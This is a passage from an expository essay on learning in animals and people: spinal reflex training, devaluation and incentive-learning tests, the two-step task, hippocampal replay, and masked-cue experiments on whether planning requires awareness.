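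The second limit is that the severed cord learns to adjust an innate response, not to acquire an arbitrary new one. Mason and Lavery, following Grau's group, call the first kind of learning "instrumental" and the second "operant". The shock already makes the leg lift, and training only keeps it up. Similarly, if a cat with a severed cord keeps hitting an obstacle as it steps on a treadmill, it starts to lift its paw higher, and continues to do so for a few steps after the obstacle is gone.

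Operant learning has to be more flexible. The same outcome must be able to strengthen many different actions, and many different outcomes must be able to strengthen the same action. A spinal cord that had learned to flex a leg to avoid shock would also have to be able to learn to straighten it if straightening avoided the shock, and to learn either movement from outcomes other than shock. In 2006, Grau and his co-workers wrote that there was "no evidence" that spinal mechanisms could do this, and that vertebrates might need a brain for it.

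By this standard, Ralph Hefferline's experiment with thumb twitches is stronger evidence than the spinal work, because an unpleasant noise has no obvious reflex connection to a thumb twitch. But his participants had intact brains and were aware of the reward.

In their 2024 review, Grau and colleagues accept that learning in the spinal cord depends heavily on existing responses, but argue that it differs from learning in the brain only in degree. A rat that presses a bar for food is also building on things rats already do to get food. When an animal is trained to blink at a tone, the tone usually has some tendency to cause a blink before training starts. Learning in the cord and learning in the brain also involve many of the same chemical processes.

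If they are right, there may be no sharp point at which learning becomes "operant", and so no obvious point at which it requires awareness. But similar chemistry doesn't mean two systems can learn the same things. A rat with an intact nervous system can learn to press a lever or pull a chain to get food, get water or turn off a shock. In Grau's experiments, the severed cord learned to hold up a leg that the shock was already lifting.

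## How experiments tell habits from planning

A severed spinal cord that holds up a leg is presumably not planning, but a rat that presses a lever for food might be. To find out, the experimenter has to change something that only a planner would take into account before acting, such as the food's location or its value to the rat, and see whether the rat changes its behaviour straight away.

### Learning a maze for nothing

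Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the classic demonstration of latent learning in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none for ten days and then food on the eleventh, as UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* describes. The next day, after a single rewarded run, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without reward but had no use for it until there was food.

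A learner that only stores values could not have done this. Suppose the maze has ten turns. After ten days without food, every turn still has a value of 0, so the rat has no reason to prefer the correct path over a dead end. The food on day 11 raises the value of the last turn only. Each day after that, some of the value spreads back one more turn, so the first turn gains nothing until about day 20. A reactive learner can speed this up by crediting every step that led to the food, but a rat that was still wandering on day 11 would also credit its detours.

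The rats' behaviour has two possible explanations other than planning. Leaving the maze may itself be a small reward. The unfed rats could then have learned slight preferences for the right turns, which they followed consistently only once food motivated them. Alternatively, the rats could have used a successor representation, which stores predictions of which places follow which. To choose the right turns, they would then have needed only to learn that the last place now contained food. The rats clearly learned more than a list of rewarded actions, but they may not have simulated the route before choosing.

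### Making the pellets worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed the value of the food instead. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, without the lever, some of the rats ate pellets and afterwards received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several pairings they ate fewer and fewer pellets. Other rats got the same pellets and injections, but at separate times, so eating the pellets was not followed by illness. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it produced no pellets.

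The rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets pressed the lever less than the comparison group. Both groups had been ill equally often, so the difference was not due to illness making the rats sluggish. The test was also run without pellets, because a reactive rat that still received them would have experienced something bad after each press and lowered its value for the lever through ordinary reactive learning. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, pressing drops in this test only if the rat knows that pressing brings pellets and uses what pellets are worth to it now.

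Researchers can also devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill of it beforehand. With either method, moderately trained rats press less for the devalued food. After much longer training, however, rats have often kept pressing for food they no longer want, which by the usual definition means the pressing has become a habit.

Dickinson proposed that long training produces habits because the rat stops noticing that its pressing makes a difference, rather than simply because it repeats the action. Early in training, the rat sometimes presses a lot and gets many pellets, and sometimes wanders off and gets none. Later it presses at a steady rate, so it no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press. On this view, short training should also produce habits if pressing more brings hardly any more food. For example, if a pellet becomes available about once a minute, a rat earns much the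 same whether it presses ten times a minute or forty. Dickinson reports that brief training of this kind does favour habits.

Later experiments with rats also suggest that the type of training matters more than the amount. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, the animals pressed a lever for alcohol, and more presses brought more alcohol. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less if they had just had alcohol than if they had just had sucrose. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, by contrast, a lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but lost that sensitivity within six. A lever that suddenly appears is a much clearer cue than one that is always there, so it may trigger the response directly more easily.

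### The rat has to taste the food first

Rats that learned to press for pellets while full don't press harder when they become hungry, at least not straight away. A planner should, because it would work out that hunger makes the pellets worth more, just as illness makes them worth less.

*Animal emotion*, a review of how researchers define emotion across species, describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine (1992). Rats that were not hungry learned to press for unfamiliar foods, either high-protein pellets or a starchy solution. Balleine then made some of the rats hungry and tested them all without giving them any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but rats that had earlier been given one of the foods while hungry adjusted their pressing. Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning.

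Likewise, rats that learned to press while hungry don't slow down when full until they have eaten the food while full. A third case, from *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, is harder to explain as a general change in energy. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which brought pellets and the other sugar water. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats did more of the action that brought the sugar water only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports incentive learning in mice as well, though in groups of only 5 to 11.

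The planner's rule uses a stored number for the value of each outcome. Suppose a full rat has learned that a pellet is worth 0.3 and that pressing brings one 90% of the time, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. When the rat gets hungry, a pellet would be worth 1 to it, but it keeps using 0.3 until it has eaten a few pellets while hungry. The stored value then rises to 1, and pressing is worth 0.9. A purely reactive rat would not change its pressing even then, because it ate those pellets without pressing. So these rats seem to plan, but with values that only direct experience of the food can update.

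A bodily need can directly change how a rat responds to a cue, whereas a learned action like pressing changes only after the rat has eaten or drunk in that state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that rats that had learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt sought out that taste when their bodies ran short of salt, before they had tasted any salt in that state.

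This makes incentive learning relevant to whether reward has to be felt. Until the rat has eaten the pellet while hungry, it doesn't combine its hunger with what it knows about the lever. Something that happens during eating must set the pellet's new value. It might be how good the pellet tastes, in which case felt pleasure would set the planner's goal. But an unfelt signal that occurs only during eating could set the value too, and the rats' behaviour fits both explanations.

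### A win that should make a planner switch

Researchers can run a devaluation test only a few times on the same animal or person. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that can test the same person for planning many times. The task has become the standard tool for separating planning from reactive choice in people.

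Each trial has two steps. The participant first chooses between two Tibetan characters. One character leads to a screen of one colour 70% of the time and another colour 30% of the time, and the other character does the reverse. On the coloured screen, she chooses between two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. These chances change slowly during the experiment, so she has to keep learning, but the link between characters and colours stays the same.

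The informative trials are those on which a character leads to the unusual screen. Suppose that the left character usually leads to pink and the right one to blue. The participant thinks the best option on the pink screen is worth 0.5 and the best on the blue screen 0.4. A planner calculates

value of left = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

value of right = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43

and chooses left. This time, left happens to lead to blue, where she picks the best option and wins. With a learning rate of one third and a win counting as 1, the value of blue rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The right character is the better way to get to blue, so a planner should now switch to it. A reactive learner only registers that it chose left and won, so it becomes keener on left. If it had started with the same two values, the next choice would look like this:

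| Learner | Value of left after the win | Value of right after the win | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.65 | 0.43 | Left |
| Planner | 0.53 | 0.57 | Right |

If left had led to pink as usual and she had won there, both learners would have chosen left again. So an experimenter can estimate how much someone plans by comparing her choices after wins on the usual screen with her choices after wins on the unusual one.

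The 17 people in the experiment each played about 200 trials, and their choices reflected both reactive learning and planning. Overall, winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would for a reactive learner, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as it would for a planner. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for the reactive learner and 39% for the planner.

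These percentages don't measure how well people can plan, because planning brings little extra reward in this task. In simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, a planner earned no more than a reactive learner. Participants who realise this have little reason to make the effort. A simplified version of the task can also fail to detect planning. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025), patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes searched less far ahead than healthy participants in a game of four-in-a-row, but neither group showed any sign of planning in the simplified two-step task.

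### Planning with the wrong model

A more serious objection is that the apparently reactive choices may be planned. Take the participant who chose left, saw the blue screen and won. She might think that the characters have swapped colours, so that left now leads to blue. If she chooses left again to get back to blue, she is planning, but with a wrong model of the game. Her choice is the same as a reactive learner's, so the standard analysis would count it as evidence that she didn't plan.

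Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, tested this idea by giving people more detailed instructions. With these, people chose mostly as planners would, with little or no reactive influence. The researchers also simulated people who plan with a wrong model of the task and found that the usual analysis can misclassify them as part planner, part reactive learner. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an article about this work, they report ample evidence that participants often misunderstand the task.

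This is a strong criticism, but better instructions may either correct people's models or persuade people to plan when they would otherwise have relied on stored values, so the result doesn't prove that Daw's participants were all confused planners. Still, it makes a reactive-looking pattern in this task weak evidence for a separate reactive system, and even weaker evidence that people were unaware of what they were doing. Someone with a wrong theory about the screens may be following it consciously, like the people in the 1950s experiments who kept listing jewels because the experimenter had murmured at "rubies".

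The analysis can also misclassify a habit as planning. After a lot of practice, a learner might pick up the rule "if the last win was on a blue screen, choose right" and store it as a habit by treating the place of the last win as part of the current situation. It would then switch exactly as a planner does, without working out where each choice leads.

### Looking for the simulation itself

In all these tests, researchers infer planning from choices. They can also look for something like a simulation in the brain. The best place to look is the hippocampus, where rats have "place cells", neurons that are each most active when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording from many of them at once, researchers can estimate where the rat is, though the cells' activity sometimes matches a place other than the rat's actual location.

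Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from cells in part of the hippocampus in rats that had to choose between paths in a maze. As a rat decided, the location decoded from these cells swept forward, first down one path and then down the other. The decoded location was ahead of the rat more often than behind it, which makes it unlikely that the rat was only recalling where it had just been.

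Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that hippocampal activity representing two paths ahead of a rat can alternate steadily, eight times a second. People consciously compare routes much more slowly, but the speed alone doesn't show whether a rat is aware of either path. It also isn't clear that the rats used the alternation. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, it got stronger as they approached the decision point but didn't seem to control which path they took.

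Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster (2013) found a closer connection with behaviour. Their rats searched an open arena for food and had to keep returning to a place they remembered. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its location to the remembered goal, and the rat tended to take a similar route. This looks a lot like planning by simulation, but the sequence might not cause the rat's choice of route, since both could follow from a decision already made elsewhere in the brain.

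Researchers have to interfere with the hippocampus to find out whether it contributes to planning. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) did this in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, using a two-step task for rats. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the task. The rat first pokes its nose into one of two ports. One port leads to the left side 80% of the time and the right side 20% of the time, and the other does the opposite. A sound tells the rat which side is available, and the rat goes there and may get some water. One side gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%, until these probabilities swap without warning.

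The rats' choices looked like planning, but less so when researchers silenced the upper part of the hippocampus with the drug muscimol. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also reduced planning. The review adds that the rats, unlike people, showed no sign of reactive choice, possibly because they had practised so much more. This is odd, since long practice is supposed to produce habits. One explanation is that the rats had learned a habit that looks like planning, such as "if water last came from the left, choose the port that usually leads left". If so, silencing the hippocampus may have made them forget where the last water came from rather than stopped them from simulating outcomes.

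People don't need such long training, so evidence from patients is useful. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019) gave the two-step task to patients with hippocampal damage after temporal lobe surgery. The patients planned less than healthy people, and the effect was related to how much of the right hippocampus was damaged, even after the researchers adjusted for the total size of the damage. The patients were also worse at remembering a place by its position relative to a boundary. Healthy people who were better at this kind of place memory also planned more, and *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* reports that differences in intelligence could not explain the link. The link was weaker in the patients.

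So the hippocampus probably helps people plan, and it may do so with the same machinery it uses for space. It isn't clear from these results what the patients had lost. Planning requires people to simulate the next screen and to remember which character usually leads to which colour, and the patients might have been unable to simulate or had trouble remembering.

The findings also conflict with the older tests, because rats with a damaged hippocampus generally still pass devaluation tests with levers. Perhaps the single step from lever to pellet is too short to need a simulation, and a simpler association is enough. If so, an animal can know what its action brings and how much it wants the result without simulating the future, and "planning" covers at least two different abilities.

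### The trouble with making people form habits

Everyone has habits, but they have been hard to produce in the laboratory. Until 2018 only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract image. Some trained for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they didn't want any more. In the test that followed, only the three-day group kept pressing for that snack.

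De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 practice trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the wires from one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come to it. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for the safe wrist.

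Ninety-nine trials is not much practice, but another of the experiments repeated Tricomi's task with 51 people and far more of it. The changes below are in presses per second, from the end of training to the test:

| Training | Average presses in training | Change for the snack people still wanted | Change for the snack they had had enough of | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day (24 people) | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.10 | 1.41 |
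| Three days (27 people) | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 | 1.39 |

The gap measures how much people took the snack's value into account, and more than 9,000 extra presses barely changed it. The Bayes factor for an effect of training was 0.27, which is evidence against one. A second test put people under time pressure by showing each image for only 0.8 seconds. They still pressed about 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

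The three-day group did agree more strongly with the statement "I pressed without having to consciously remember to". This was only one of four questions about automatic behaviour, and two of the others showed no difference. But it suggests that an action can come to feel automatic while still depending on its outcome, so a person's sense that she acted without thinking is poor evidence that she acted out of habit.

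De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Their participants heard every day that they didn't have to press if they didn't want any more snacks, whereas Tricomi's heard it only on the first day. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy scanner, and stress may make it harder to act on a goal. Rats trained with a choice of two actions tend to stay goal-directed, and most of the human tasks also offered a choice. Finally, three days may be too short. One diary study found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, ranging from 18 to 254.

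Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. The cinema seems to have triggered the eating.

A person may fail a devaluation test because she is bad at planning, not because she has formed a habit. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do worse on these tests, and many researchers took this to mean that they form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues think poor goal-directed control is a more likely explanation. They cite studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, while their sensitivity was unrelated to how reactive they were.

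Other studies have cast similar doubt on the human tests. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks meant to measure habits. If they all measured the same thing, people who scored high on one should have scored high on the others, but most of the correlations were near zero or negative. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test in which people had seemed to respond out of habit, and found that their knowledge of the outcomes could have guided their responses.

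### Memory and repetition instead of stored values

Habits are hard to find in human experiments, and reactive learning by the value rule may be too. The rule fits people's choices well in many simple tasks, but Collins (2025) argues in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that this doesn't show people learn by it. They might instead be holding the right answers in working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps in mind for a few seconds. A flexible enough value model can produce the same choices if its learning rate is high.

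Collins reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people. In the main task, participants learn which of three buttons is correct for each of several images, and find out after each press whether they were right. The number of images varies from two to six. Participants can easily keep the answers for two images in mind but not for six, so any slower learning process should become visible with six.

The evidence comes from people's mistakes. A learner that follows the value rule should avoid a button that was wrong before. For example, if all three buttons start at 0.33 for a picture of a triangle and the learning rate is 0.1, a wrong press lowers that button's value to about 0.30. People avoided their earlier mistakes when there were few images. But with six images, in most of the datasets, their errors showed no sign that they had learned from being wrong. In two datasets, late in learning, they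 even preferred the wrong button they had pressed more often to the other wrong one.

The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that is unaffected by the outcome. In the example, this process would raise the strength of the wrong button from 0.33 to 0.40 simply because the participant pressed it. It closely resembles the habit system that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed. Collins found the same pattern in a version of the experiment with 34 people, where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

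In Collins's simulations, the slow process performed at chance on its own. But when working memory guided some of the choices towards the better option, the slow process soon favoured that option too, and it behaved like a learner that stores values. This would explain why researchers could mistake it for one.

Other recent work also finds more memory and less gradual updating in human choices than the value rule assumes. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used artificial neural networks to find out what a model has to store to predict people's choices in a large dataset. Successful models needed separate memories that kept a richer record of the past than a single running estimate of reward. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* looked at a game with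 four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. When a person chose an option, the reward replaced that option's old value, so an option that had paid 80 points ten times and then paid 20 counted as worth 20.

If Collins is right, much of what looks like reactive learning from reward in people combines working memory, which responds to reward, with a second process that doesn't register it. People can usually report the contents of their working memory, but the second process might run without awareness. The tasks favour this result, though, because they use a handful of images and give immediate feedback as a point or the words "correct" and "incorrect", rather than food, drugs or pain. The tasks also don't show that other animals learn this way. The mice that Greenstreet and colleagues trained had dopamine signals for both repetition and reward.

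Collins's account might also explain how E.P., the amnesic patient, learned eight pairs of objects over many weeks. His brief memory of each correct choice may have led him to repeat it, and each repetition would have strengthened a habit that outlasted the memory. This is a guess, but an experimenter could test it by giving such a patient a distracting task between trials. If brief memories guide the learning, distraction should slow it considerably.

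## Whether planning can run without awareness

Theories that divide the mind into two systems often treat reactive learning as unconscious and planning as conscious. For example, a driver might turn into a closed road out of habit, without thinking, but work out another route consciously. According to Cherkaoui, these theories claim that planning requires explicit processes and reactive learning doesn't.

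There are two claims here, and one could be true without the other: that planning requires awareness, and that reactive learning is unconscious.

The first claim is vague until we specify what the planner is supposed to be aware of. To plan her route, the driver has to recognize the junction, know where the roads lead, know how much she wants to get home, and put all this together. She could be unaware of any of these pieces, or she could be aware of all of them without noticing that she had combined them. Most experiments hide only one piece, and many don't involve working out consequences when the choice is made.

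### Cues that signal a particular reward

Some of the best evidence that planning needs awareness comes from the Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer task. It tests whether a cue that signals a reward changes what people do to get rewards. In the version used in *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice* (Garofalo, Sagliano and colleagues, 2020), participants collected drinks for a thirsty camel.

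Participants first learned what clicking on each of three squares on a screen did. One square usually produced a picture of apple juice, another usually produced a picture of orange juice, and the third never produced either. They then learned what three abstract images signalled. One usually came before apple juice, another usually came before orange juice, and the third never came before either. In this second stage, the juice appeared whatever the participants did.

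In the final phase, an image flashed between masks, and participants chose between two of the squares. Clicking no longer produced anything. The images had never affected what the squares earned, so a perfect player would ignore them, but they often influence people's choices. The effect is specific if the apple-juice image makes participants prefer the apple-juice square to the orange-juice square. It is general if the same image makes them click more on the orange-juice square when the only alternative is the empty square.

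Someone who had stored only values could show the general effect. Each juice came 80% of the time, so if each juice is worth 1, both juice squares and both juice images have a value of 0.8. Seeing a high-value image might make her keener to click on anything that brings a reward. But these values couldn't lead her to favour the apple-juice square when she sees the apple-juice image, because the two never appeared together in training and are linked only by apple juice. To show the specific effect, she must have stored which juice goes with each image and each square.

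This is what Garofalo and colleagues found:

| Experiment | Image | Specific effect | General effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (30 people) | 600 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| First | 16 milliseconds | No | Yes |
| Second (30 people) | 600 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 33 milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Third (15 people) | 33 milliseconds, correctly identified | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 33 milliseconds, not identified | No | Yes |

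They conclude that an unseen cue can push people towards reward in general, but only a consciously seen cue can push them towards a particular reward. This would fit the idea that stored values can guide behaviour without awareness, but that using knowledge of outcomes requires it.

The evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. Only the third experiment checked awareness on every trial. In the first, Garofalo and colleagues relied on a pilot study and on earlier research to establish that people can't see an image for 16 milliseconds. The Bayes factor for the missing specific effect there was 0.36, just short of the usual threshold for saying that an effect is absent. In the third experiment it was 0.32, but the 95% range for the effect on unidentified images ran from −0.72 to 0.66, which includes the average of 0.63 for identified ones. (The reported shares of "seen" and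 "unseen" trials in this experiment also add up to 105%, so something is wrong with at least one of them.)

There is another problem with how the third experiment sorted its trials. After each choice, participants said which image had appeared, or that none had. The researchers counted a trial as unseen if the participant named the wrong image. Suppose someone glimpses the apple-juice image and mistakes it for the orange-juice one. She will tend to click on the orange-juice square, which counts against a specific effect. But she still thinks she saw a juice image, so she will show the usual general effect. Partly conscious mistakes could therefore produce the same pattern that Garofalo and colleagues attribute to unconscious processing.

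The general effect also conflicts with the later masked gambling experiment by Skora and colleagues, in which people learned about symbols in plain view and then failed to respond to them when they were masked. They point out that a masked winning symbol might have triggered an automatic tendency to approach, raising people's scores without any deliberate choice, but they found no sign of this. Both experiments tested masked cues that people had already learned about consciously, so the general effect needs replication before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

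Even if the results hold up, they concern only part of what a planner does. The specific effect requires knowledge of the outcome, but not simulation. The image may just bring apple juice to mind, which brings the apple-juice square to mind. A planner who worked out the consequences of each click would notice that the image didn't change those consequences. So the experiment suggests that people may need to see a cue consciously for it to call up a particular reward, which would be an obstacle to unconscious planning in some situations. But it can't show that someone who had that information would need to be aware of it to plan.

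### Value that spreads to unrewarded pictures

*Preference by Association* (Wimmer and Shohamy, 2012) reports one of the best-known results on the other side. Suppose a person sees a photograph of a lake together with a blue pattern, and later wins money when the blue pattern appears alone. If she then has to choose between the lake and another photograph, she may choose the lake, although it was never followed by a reward. Wimmer and Shohamy found a bias of this kind in a brain-imaging study. Activity in the hippocampus and reactivation of the associated memories both predicted the bias.

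Press reports called the bias unconscious. Medical Xpress' *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias* (2012) suggests that companies could exploit it by giving a new product the colour, logo or font of an old one. Little has to be unconscious in this example, since a shopper can see the logo and remember the old product without realizing that the logo is why she picked up the new one.

Wimmer and Shohamy's participants also saw the pictures and the money. Cherkaoui describes them as unable to report how the pictures were linked, so they would have been aware of the cue and the reward but unaware of the rule. Such effects may be less unconscious than this suggests, however. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* reports an experiment with 235 people in which the outcome of choosing one painting changed how much people valued the painting they had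 turned down. The effect was stronger in people who did better on a surprise test of which paintings had appeared together. They could have used those memories when they chose, though the result doesn't prove that they did so consciously.

It also isn't clear that anyone simulated anything when choosing. The brain scans suggest that the money reactivated the memory of the paired picture, and that some of the money's value spread to that picture at the time. If so, the lake already had a stored value when the person chose, and she only had to look it up.

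Cherkaoui's experiments on conscious learning support the opposite view. They compared two orders of events. In one, people saw two cues together and then learned that one of them predicted a reward, as in the lake example. In the other, they learned about the reward before seeing the cues together. In both cases, people came to prefer the cue that had never directly predicted the reward. But when the experimenter then broke the connection between the other cue and the reward, or made the reward worthless, this preference weakened only in people who had seen the cues together first.

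A stored value for the lake shouldn't fall just because the blue pattern no longer leads to money. The drop suggests that people followed the link from the lake to the pattern to the money when they chose. Cherkaoui also found that people would do less work to see a cue like the lake than to see one they had met after learning about the reward. This too suggests that the lake has little value of its own, but he accepts that both processes might happen at once.

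Doll, Shohamy and Daw (2015), in *Multiple memory systems as substrates for multiple decision systems*, found that people who generalized more between related items also planned more in a separate decision task. How much they generalized was not significantly related to how reactive they were. Spreading value to an unrewarded picture may well therefore use some of the same abilities as planning. However, the most convincing evidence that people follow the links when they choose comes from experiments that did not hide the links from them.

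### Inferences from words that nobody saw

Katharina Henke and her co-workers have tried to keep people unaware of the links themselves. In *Unconscious Relational Inference Recruits the Hippocampus* (Reber, Luechinger and colleagues, 2012), young men saw masked pairs of words, such as "winter" with "red" and, separately, "red" with "computer". About a minute later they judged visible pairs of words. The masked pairs affected their responses to "winter" and "computer", which had never appeared together, and the hippocampus was involved. Reber and colleagues take this as evidence that people can combine separate memories without being aware of either.

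If they are right, people can build part of a planner's model without awareness. A planner that knows that a lever opens a door, and that the door leads to food, has to combine the two facts in a similar way. But in this experiment no action led to an outcome, and there was no reward. Participants may also have made the inference, connecting "winter" with "computer", before they judged the visible words, because the masked pairs affected their reaction times while the pairs were still appearing. Reber, Do Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Intracranial EEG correlates of implicit relational inference within the hippocampus*, discuss the possibility that people make inferences when they take in information, and not only when they retrieve it.

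*Integrating Events Across Levels of Consciousness* reports a related experiment with a good check on awareness. Its 57 participants more often said that two unrelated words fitted together if one came from a masked pair and the other from a corresponding visible pair. The researchers used the same straight-line method as in the masked gamble with pictures of objects, and estimated that someone who couldn't tell the masked words apart at all would still say "fit" 2.3 percentage points more often for connected words (p = 0.025). This positive result is interesting because the corresponding estimate for the gamble was about zero, but the effect is small and has a wide margin of error.

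Results like these have a simpler possible explanation, called priming. A masked word might make related ideas come to mind a little more easily without the brain storing any link between the two words. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* reports a similar experiment with faces and occupations. It gives priming alone as a possible explanation for its findings, but concludes that people more likely stored the pairs.

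*Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness* presents a more direct challenge. In its five experiments, participants were shown masked pairs of objects, some related and some not. When they could see the pairs, their responses and brain activity differed between related and unrelated objects. When they couldn't, as judged by both their own reports and their test performance, there was no convincing sign that the brain had registered the relation. Recognizing a familiar relation should presumably be easier than learning two new ones and combining them. The tasks differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute Reber and colleagues, but it makes their result more surprising and independent replication more important.

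### Unseen food after a meal

A planner's choices should change when an outcome loses its value. "Food images engage subliminal motivation to seek food" (Ziauddeen et al., 2012) looks like evidence that this can happen with pictures people don't consciously see, because the effect of the unseen food pictures depended on what the participants had just eaten. Garofalo and di Pellegrino (2017), in their commentary on *Monetary, Food, and Social Rewards Induce Similar Pavlovian-to-Instrumental Transfer Effects*, call this sensory-specific satiety. After a bowl of crisps, for example, a person wants crisps less but may still want chocolate.

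This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that unseen cues convey only a general sense of reward. If an unseen picture of crisps loses its effect while one of chocolate doesn't, the brain must have distinguished the two foods and used up-to-date information about their value.

But this result could have a simpler explanation than planning. Eating crisps may weaken a person's response to anything that looks like them. A picture of crisps shows the outcome itself, whereas a lever or an abstract image only leads to it, so her lack of appetite can affect her response without her working out that an action will bring crisps. The rats that sought out a taste linked with salt when they were short of salt showed a similarly direct effect. An unseen picture of food is therefore not equivalent to an unseen cue in a devaluation test.

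The awareness check matters here as well, because even a rough glimpse may be enough to recognize a familiar food. Garofalo and di Pellegrino mention the experiment in a single sentence that doesn't describe the check. (In the sentence before, they say that the first masked gamble hid the outcomes, when it actually hid the cues.)

### Planning before the choice

Gershman and colleagues found signs that students used Dyna-style updating between choices. The students came to prefer a picture after learning that the screen it led to paid well. Nobody hid anything from them, so the question is whether the students updated the picture's value without consciously thinking about it.

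Some results suggest that the students didn't work it out at the moment of choice. Those who changed their preference more did not take detectably longer to choose. Counting tones during the final choices made no difference either. The Bayes factor for an effect of counting was about 0.24, which is evidence against an effect. It was about 0.20 when Gershman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 students and told them clearly that the second screen no longer affected their pay.

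Other results suggest that the updating depended on resources that people also use for conscious thinking. Among students who had no tones to count, those with better working memory changed their preferences more (r = 0.33). Counting tones while learning about the second screens reduced the change when students had 30 learning trials, but not when they had 50. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the extra trials gave the students who were counting more opportunity to replay what they had learned. But the extra trials also gave them more time for occasional conscious thoughts about which picture leads to the blue screen.

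The experiments didn't measure awareness in a way that could decide between these explanations. An experimenter could interrupt the students at random moments and ask what was on their minds. If those who never mentioned the pictures changed their preferences as much as the others, that would be decent evidence for unconscious updating. It still wouldn't be evidence for unconscious planning at the moment of choice, because on this account the students weren't planning then.

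### Reactive learning is usually conscious too

The second claim, that automatic processes are unconscious, is easier to reject. Shea and Frith point out that a process can run automatically on conscious information. The driver who turned into the closed road, for example, could see the junction clearly.

In reward-learning experiments, people usually see the cue, know which button they pressed and see what they have won. The masked gambles are a good test of whether reactive learning can happen without some of this awareness, because a learner with only the value rule could master them. When the cue was well hidden, learning mostly disappeared.

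Skora and colleagues compare their participants' tendency to repeat an action after a win to the value rule with a learning rate of 1. It is about as simple as reactive learning gets, yet the participants were fully aware of the outcome that drove it. (The comparison isn't perfect, because such a learner should also switch after a loss, and the participants switched only about half the time.)

Transfer tasks show a similar connection between awareness and supposedly automatic effects. Garofalo and di Pellegrino describe studies by Lee Hogarth and colleagues in which a reward cue affected only the people who could say what it signalled. In another study, people who said they had deliberately followed the cue showed a larger general effect. This result fits poorly with the equation, because stored values could explain the general effect, which apparently survives without awareness.

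Garofalo and di Pellegrino aren't convinced that this rules out an unconscious influence. They point out that researchers usually exclude people who can't report what the cue signalled, without testing whether those people have learned anything implicitly. If they have learned nothing, no learning could influence their choices, and comparing them with aware people shows only that learning matters. Garofalo and di Pellegrino also mention unpublished results from patients with frontal damage, who showed a transfer effect without evidence that they explicitly knew what the cues signalled.

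The experiments on severed spinal cords and thumb twitches suggest that some simple reactive learning is unconscious. But a person whose choices fit a reactive rule may still have been aware of the cue, the reward or the rule.

### Measuring planning and awareness together

Researchers need to measure both planning and awareness in the same people to settle whether planning requires awareness. The masked-gamble experiments measured awareness, but a reactive learner could solve the gambles. Gershman and colleagues separated different ways of using a model, but did not measure awareness.

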